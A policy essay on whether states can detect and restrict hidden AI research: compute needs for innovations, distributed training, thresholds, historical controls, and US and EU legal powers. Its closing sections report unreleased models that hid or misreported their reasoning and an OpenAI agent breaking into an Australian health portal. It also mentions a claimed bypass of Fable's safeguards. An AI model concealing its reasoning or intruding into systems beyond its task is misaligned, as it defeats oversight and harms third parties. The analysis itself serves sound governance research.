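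It is uncertain whether the US government would run its own advanced AI project. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that the government would run the project behind the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. Their average estimate was 34 per cent, assuming that somebody in the United States would develop such a system by 2035. To count as running the project, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and also acquire the finished model. Regulating a company or buying its model afterwards did not count.

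The participants thought the most likely version of the project, at 14 per cent, was a government-led consortium of several laboratories, which would be hard to hide, so they were not forecasting a secret one. If there was a project, they gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, which makes the overall chance of a project under such control about 16 per cent. The average 90 per cent interval around the main forecast ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and the participants barely changed their minds after discussion. The workshop is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the government would be both the regulator and a developer, but it provides little evidence about whether the government would break its own rules.

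Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would threaten democracy even if it worked as intended. If superintelligence gave a state a decisive military advantage over other states, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, making a successful coup much easier. Haste and secrecy would also prevent public debate about the project while it was still weak enough to stop. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment.

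The argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption from people who favour a race, without defending it themselves. If progress were more gradual, courts and legislatures would have more time to respond. But the weaker claim that secrecy removes the usual checks does not depend on superintelligence, and the Biopreparat case supports it. A domestic research ban could make the problem worse by removing every private competitor and leaving an exempt agency with the country's only advanced AI project.

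### What legislatures and inspectors have caught

Legislatures have been better at investigating secret programmes after a leak than at finding them. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was looking for waste in military spending, began asking about a large plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. Truman was fully briefed on the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945, more than three years after Soviet intelligence first reported on it. A foreign government can therefore know about a secret project when most legislators in the country running it do not.

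In 1975, a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, led by Frank Church, revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. Nixon had ordered the destruction of such stocks five years earlier. The agency's own staff had come across the toxin that year. The committee exposed the breach only after public scandals had given it unusual powers and political support.

Some legislators have known about a secret programme but been unable to tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules barred him from saying so. Snowden's disclosures began three months later.

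International inspectors have a mixed record too. Before the Gulf War of 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret programme, part of it in a complex they were visiting. United Nations inspectors with much greater powers later made progress on Iraq's biological weapons by using purchase records. These showed that the country had imported far more growth medium, the material used to culture bacteria, than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in July 1995, and revealed much more after a senior official defected the following month.

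Davis reported in 1999 that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no biological weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its old ones years before. Once a government has hidden a programme, other people may not believe it has stopped, even when it has. An AI inspectorate would need a way to find a hidden project and a way to confirm that it had ended, such as accounting for its chips and interviewing its former staff.

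### How to get a fairer measure of leaks

Historians could reduce the selection problem by drawing a random sample of old classified research programmes from released government files, including programmes nobody had heard of, instead of starting from scandals. For each one they would record how many people knew its purpose, how long it lasted, and whether a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service found out. If 200 programmes each lasted ten years, with an average of 500 people who knew their purpose, and 40 leaked, the rate would be 40 leaks per million people who knew per year. Foreign archives would help historians find leaks that the government never noticed. The sample would still miss programmes whose files officials had destroyed or kept secret.

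An experiment could measure some of the harms of secrecy. A funder could give 40 teams the same harmless machine-learning problem and the same compute, then let half share everything while the other half worked in separate compartments. The difference in results would show how much dividing knowledge slowed the work, and outside reviewers could count the safety problems each group missed.

No experiment can establish whether a government would obey its own ban on a technology it badly wanted, but the terms of the law would give some indication. The law could allow inspectors to enter classified sites, trace secret spending and take violations to court without the defence ministry's permission, which nobody could do with Biopreparat. If it exempted military and intelligence agencies, the government would have reserved the right to continue its own research.

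## How much AI research can be done on little hardware

Even a law that exempted no agencies would work only as well as inspectors could find the research. If every useful advance took thousands of chips, inspectors would need to watch only the large data centres. The evidence so far suggests that people can invent many new methods on very little hardware, but need much more to find out which ones are useful and to build a leading model with them.

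### The hardware behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, reported using in those models or their predecessors. For the paper that introduced each innovation, he estimated how many calculations all the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

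Estimating what AI research requires means measuring both the number of calculations and the speed of the hardware, because some methods take very little calculation but a lot of hardware. One example is ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips. Its inventors did almost no training to test it, but they used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations studied took a negligible number of calculations.

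Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total calculations at the amount used to train GPT-2. Scher rounds that amount to 10²¹, which eight H100s would reach in about 35 hours at 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip. The chips would cost roughly $250,000, which a small company could afford but most hobbyists could not. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The draft treaty would let people own twice as many chips without monitoring, so it has to rely on its separate ban on research.

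The transformer was one of the innovations that took little computing power. Its inventors at Google trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett puts the total at 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which a single H100 could do in about 11 hours.

These figures leave out a lot of work. Barnett counted only the experiments in the first paper on each method, not the failed attempts before it or the larger tests after it. He had no information on methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and he excluded reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers who have plenty of chips tend to use them, and many could probably have managed with fewer.

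That makes the trend in his data hard to interpret. The number of calculations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, while the computing speed a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and those that needed real training would typically use about 10²⁴ calculations. A regulator could find a cluster of that size through chip sales records. But the growth may have happened only because AI companies became richer. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for different kinds of innovation. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

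### Gains that appear only at scale

Barnett counts the transformer and a minor adjustment as one innovation each, so his study does not show which innovations mattered most. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

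The researchers first removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main earlier design for language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

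They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By their estimate, it reached about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017, and about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. Another innovation that depended on scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two innovations account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ calculations, all the progress since 2012 would amount to only about a 20-fold gain.

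The largest of these numbers are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 30 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model). Leading models have hundreds of billions or more, so a small error in the measured trend would change the 350-fold figure considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

### Cheap to invent, expensive to confirm

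The two studies are compatible because inventing a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. The transformer's inventors needed only one machine, but most of its value appeared when companies trained much larger models. A hidden group with 16 chips might therefore invent the next transformer, but it would need a large cluster to get most of the benefit, and it might not realise how good its idea was.

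Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers whom Scher cites, are among the practitioners who report that many promising ideas fail at scale. Suppose that one such idea in ten works at scale, and that a hidden group has 20 that passed its small tests. About two of them would be valuable, but the group wouldn't know which. Testing all 20 at 10²³ calculations each would take 16 H100s about four years. A thousand H100s could do it in just over three weeks, but the state could find them much more easily.

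Small tests can mislead, as they did in research on how to balance model size against training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later researchers traced this mistake partly to the small size of the models tested. DeepMind published the correction in 2022, after training more than 400 models and then a final one, Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Of the two innovations that mattered most, then, only this one took a lot of compute to develop.

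Small experiments can reveal something about how a method scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared tiny models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size. They already knew that the transformer had succeeded, and a group testing an unknown method would be less sure what a similar trend meant. Even so, a careful group could probably discard many bad ideas this way, so the need for large tests is a weaker safeguard than the practitioners' remarks suggest.

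### How better methods weaken a fixed threshold

Lawmakers set compute thresholds because they worry about what a model can do, but as methods improve, developers can eventually reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and related it to each model's training compute, *F*:

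C = k log F + b

Here *k* is the benefit from additional compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. Three families of Llama models, each using one method at different sizes, gave an estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ calculations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A thousand H100s would take more than three years to do 10²⁶ calculations, but about a month to do 3 × 10²⁴.

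The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, depending on which family of Llama models they used. The table shows how much the rate matters for a capability that needs 10²⁶ calculations today. It includes the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023 and the threefold rate assumed for the draft treaty.

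| Yearly gain in efficiency | Calculations needed after two years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, and they call this a weakness. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, improvements help less in smaller training runs, so the compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly as it approaches 10²². A ban on research should also slow progress.

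More recent figures suggest that progress may have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better data also reduce this error, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times faster. But setting a threshold that assumes the old rate still holds would be risky.

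DeepSeek-V3 shows that better methods can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model, but not enough to make training it practical on very little hardware. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its developers trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama model that performed about equally well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is right, 16 of the same chips would have taken about 20 years to train the model.

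### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so regulators and researchers have had to rely on outside estimates. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*.

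According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models. Anthropic once called this threshold a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the company's recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened its rivals.

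If efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to cover more and more universities and ordinary companies.

Anthropic's disclosure also makes it look easier to hide a project. About 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ calculations in four months. They would need a little over 10 megawatts and cost around $310 million, so the site would be much smaller than those Epoch AI focuses on in its satellite images. A group copying a known method might need little more compute than that one training run, while a group developing its own would also need compute for experiments.

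The LessWrong user backslashN worried that this undermines the scenario in which America and China make research public but monitor nearly all large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He added that the relevant threshold is the amount of compute a model needs before the more dangerous abilities appear. Nobody has established that amount, and better methods would keep reducing it.

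### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually keep the chips for a training run close together, because they have to exchange results after every step. Large companies can link several of their own data centres with very fast connections, and Google trained its Gemini Ultra model this way in 2023. Splitting a run like this does little to hide a project, because each site is still large.

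Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine what their copies have learned. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, exchanged data about 500 times less often than ordinary training in its main experiments. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² calculations, based on the size of the model and its data. That is six times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval, but about a seventeenth of the level it would ban. Two years later, larger runs are presumably practical. Barnett names both projects as examples of progress that could make it much harder to limit large training runs.

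Spreading the work across many sites weakens the physical traces at each one, since a cluster of 16 chips uses too little power to stand out. But the project still needs at least as many chips in total as it would at a single site, and usually more, because slow connections between sites leave the chips idle some of the time.

Using more sites also makes the project more likely to be discovered. A thousand H100s in clusters of 16 would need 63 sites. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the authorities would have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one that year. They could then use its network connections to look for the others. Regular traffic between the sites might also be a clue, though encryption would hide its contents and many ordinary businesses exchange large files too.

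### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems did most of the research, a hidden project would need few skilled people. Fewer people could then go missing or inform on the project, and compute would be the main trace left. Scher considers AI systems considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that can run on consumer hardware.

The amount of compute a hidden project needed would depend on what limits research. Suppose a team spends half its time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the research would go only twice as fast. If experiments took up 90 per cent of the time, it would go only about 11 per cent faster. AI systems might also choose better experiments and need fewer, but they would have to run on the same chips as the experiments.

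Scher notes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is not publicly known, and that earlier studies disagree. A small hidden project will stay slow if compute is the main limit, however many artificial researchers it has, but if good ideas are the main limit, a few dozen chips could become much more dangerous than they are now.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that existing estimates make new methods look better than they would on a fixed number of chips, because companies have been using more compute each year. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ calculations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with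 10²⁵ calculations, the old methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times.

Davidson thinks the difference is small for AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months. The difference would matter more for a hidden project whose hardware never grew. After three years at these rates, its methods would be about 16 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 37 times. The difference could be larger if the project had only a thousandth of a leading company's compute, since some of the best methods might barely help it.

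Automation would also make some monitoring easier to justify, since recording everything an AI system does is less intrusive than recording everything a scientist types. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing jobs, showing how long each ran, what kind of work it was, and which model and data it used. Auditors could then check what share of compute went to making models more capable. In one of the paper's examples, slowing development would cut that share from 66 to 20 per cent.

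Dean and Larsen admit the basic version of their system could not reliably verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough to manage a whole company's pace, but 6 per cent of 100,000 chips is 6,000, far more than Barnett's less compute-intensive innovations needed. Logs of customers' conversations with AI systems would also reveal a great deal about the customers, and a group running an openly published model on its own chips would not send its logs to anyone.

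### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

AI companies already have much of the missing evidence. They know how many ideas passed their small tests, how many of those worked at scale, and how much compute they used on the failures. Davidson wants them to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's compute. A regulator could require companies to report these figures confidentially, since publishing details of successful methods would help the people it was trying to stop.

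A direct trial would be better evidence of what a small group can do. A government could give 20 teams 16 H100s each for six months, without access to anything larger, and then test each team's best idea on a secure cluster, using 10²³ calculations per test. Each test would take about 28,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, all 20 tests would cost about $1.4 million, plus the teams' salaries and chips. Half the teams could use the best available AI systems to do most of the research, which would show how much automation makes up for a shortage of hardware.

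The government would then compare the teams' gains with those of a well-equipped laboratory over the same six months. If the small teams achieved even a third as much, monitoring large data centres would only delay dangerous capabilities, and the state would need a way to find or deter small groups. If nearly all their ideas failed at scale, the state could concentrate on large clusters and leave most researchers alone. Even that result would not rule out a small team inventing something as important as the transformer, because such innovations are too rare for a trial of 20 teams to measure how often they occur.

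## What legal controls on research have achieved

If a few people with little hardware can invent a new method, a state has to decide what to regulate. Past laws have restricted what researchers publish, what public money pays for, the equipment and materials researchers need, and the organisations they work in.

| What the law restricts | Precedent | What it prohibited | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
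| Publication | American nuclear secrecy | Disclosing how nuclear weapons work | A newspaper printed the secret while a magazine was fighting in court to publish it |
| Publication and sale | American cryptography | Exporting strong encryption without a licence | Foreign customers got weak products for years, but the methods spread |
| Funding | Virus research, 2014 to 2017 | New federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | Some projects stopped, but others did not depend on the money |
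| Materials | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Holding them outside official control | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but no private group does |
| Organisations | British embryo research | Growing human embryos for more than 14 days | Laboratories stopped at the limit |

### Nuclear designs and nuclear materials

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Such information is "born secret", meaning the law restricts it from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. A ban on publishing better ways to train AI would work much the same way.

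In 1979 the government used the law against *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication of his article. Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking it would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

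While the magazine appealed, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen put similar information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The court order had delayed Morland's article by about six months, and the publicity had encouraged amateurs to look for the secret. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally restrict ideas that people work out for themselves.

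The US government already had reason to doubt that secrecy would prevent people from designing a bomb. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb, which is simpler than a hydrogen bomb, using only public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years.

But they could not have built it without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which take an industrial plant to make. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. Alliances and treaties are part of the reason, and so is the difficulty of getting the material. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Even with those designs and a government's money, Pakistan needed roughly a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium.

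Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, but restricting them is a less reliable control. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

For most of the Cold War, American law treated encryption as a weapon. In the early 1990s a company could usually export an encryption product only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by using about 250 ordinary computers to try one after another. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which allow about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys.

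The export limit therefore left foreign customers with poor security, roughly as intended, but it did not keep the methods in America. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules treated printed books differently from software, so MIT Press could publish the program's source code as a book. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Thousands of such orders are in force, but officials review only what people try to patent.

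The Clinton administration tried to control the equipment instead. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with a court order could combine the halves and listen. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people outside government wanted the chip because they could get encryption without a back door, and the administration gave up on it in 1996.

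Monitoring features in AI chips might fare better than the Clipper chip did. Anyone could write encryption software, but only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, so buyers would have few alternatives. As with the Clipper chip, though, the monitoring itself may not work, and outsiders may be the ones who discover this.

### Why courts treat code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the American constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000 another appeals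 court reached a similar conclusion in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website.

These rulings left room to regulate code. In 2001 a third appeals court agreed that code was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. A government defending a ban on AI code would probably make the same argument.

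Commercial pressure did at least as much as the courts to loosen the limits on exporting encryption. American software companies were losing foreign sales, online shopping needed strong encryption, and in January 2000 the administration removed most of the limits. The limits had mainly delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. They also left a vulnerability, since researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could make browsers use them.

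### Pauses and funding rules in biology

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, nearly all the laboratories that published their work complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume with precautions matched to their risks. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

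The pause probably worked because few laboratories had the technique, their leaders knew one another, and everyone expected to resume soon. But Soviet scientists continued such experiments while their government was building its secret weapons programme. An AI pause would mean companies giving up far more money, for longer, with less trust between them.

The grant conditions then changed how people did the research. Several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the American rules. Researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA before NIH had certified it as safe, and later repeated the work. The company Genentech avoided the strictest precautions by making its insulin genes chemically, and it won the race in 1978. A rule that restricts one method can give an advantage to people who find another.

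In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then passed an ordinance allowing them under supervision. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Its experience shows that regulation does not always make researchers leave, though the city did not try to end the work permanently.

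Virus research was a harder test of funding rules. In 2011 two teams created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012. The Dutch government made one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, apply for an export licence before publishing, which it granted. Flu researchers also agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

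In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause too, and soon exempted some of them. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a review for risky proposals. President Trump ordered another halt in 2025.

A rule attached to research funding affects only people who need the money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said they should have consulted it first, and the university replied that NIH had not funded the experiments. Private companies pay for almost all frontier AI research, so conditions on federal grants would mostly bind universities and leave most of that research uncovered.

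Since 1990 British law has required a licence for research on human embryos and has made it a crime to grow one for more than 14 days. For 25 years the limit hardly affected researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge, England, and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped because of the limit, although in New York it was only a professional guideline.

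The 14-day rule on embryo research is the most encouraging precedent for a legal limit on research. But an AI inspector would have to apply a much vaguer definition than a count of days. Embryo researchers also need donated embryos, which come from clinics that the regulator already licenses.

### What the US government can do to AI developers

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that nothing in this system authorises mandatory licensing of the development or release of models.

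The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the system could miss important models if developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

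Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company to act. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. He describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

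David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

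The legal basis was also doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But someone who sends Fable a question gets only an answer, not the model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The Commerce Department had previously held that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The department might reply that foreign companies could train their own models on Fable's answers if they collected enough of them. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government relaxed the controls a week later, so the dispute ended without a clear answer.

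*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable returned on 30 June, after 18 days. By then the letter had probably also influenced OpenAI. On 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got permission for a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. That seems right about releases, although OpenAI was already working with the government and might have agreed anyway.

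The episode shows how quickly a state can act against a declared organisation. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. But both this power and the voluntary framework mainly control who can use a finished model. The ban on foreign employees came closest to restricting research, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

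The power is also easy to abuse. Rozenshtein, Rasser and the Center for American Progress criticise the lack of a proper process, and Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if it is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. The government's technical judgement would be harder to trust if its testers were under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

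None of these powers works well on a model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the developer loses control once the weights are released, so export controls have to apply before release. According to *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

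### The European Union's powers and their exceptions

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

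The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose one if its training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, as well as models that exist only for scientific research. Lawyers disagree about how far these exceptions go. Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI agent, and the agent breaks into somebody else's computer. The company could say that the Act did not apply because the model was never on the market. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify can begin before training ends, so the lawmakers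 must have meant some duties to start before release. It could also say that the exception does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the company might reply that it never meant the test to leave the laboratory.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops it. A European government could therefore enforce the Act against every company in the country and still run its own secret programme.

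A company that trained a forbidden model and never sold it might therefore be outside the Act. An explanatory passage suggests that internal use may count if it is essential to a product the company sells, so a laboratory that used a hidden model to run its public services might still be covered. The Commission or a court would have to decide. The Act mainly regulates products, and a state that wanted to restrict research would need to remove the exception that most researchers rely on.

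### What regulators miss inside known companies

The gap between research and release matters more when the strongest models stay inside the laboratory. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

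OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. The employees' accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company, in its reported reply, denied having stronger models.

A rule that applies at release gives a company a reason to delay release. In the meantime, the company can still use the model to write code, run experiments and design the next model, which is the work a research ban would try to stop. The American framework's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so a company that planned no release would have no date to count from.

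Governments may not hear about serious accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that officials were furious about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts that revealed delays on the government's side too.

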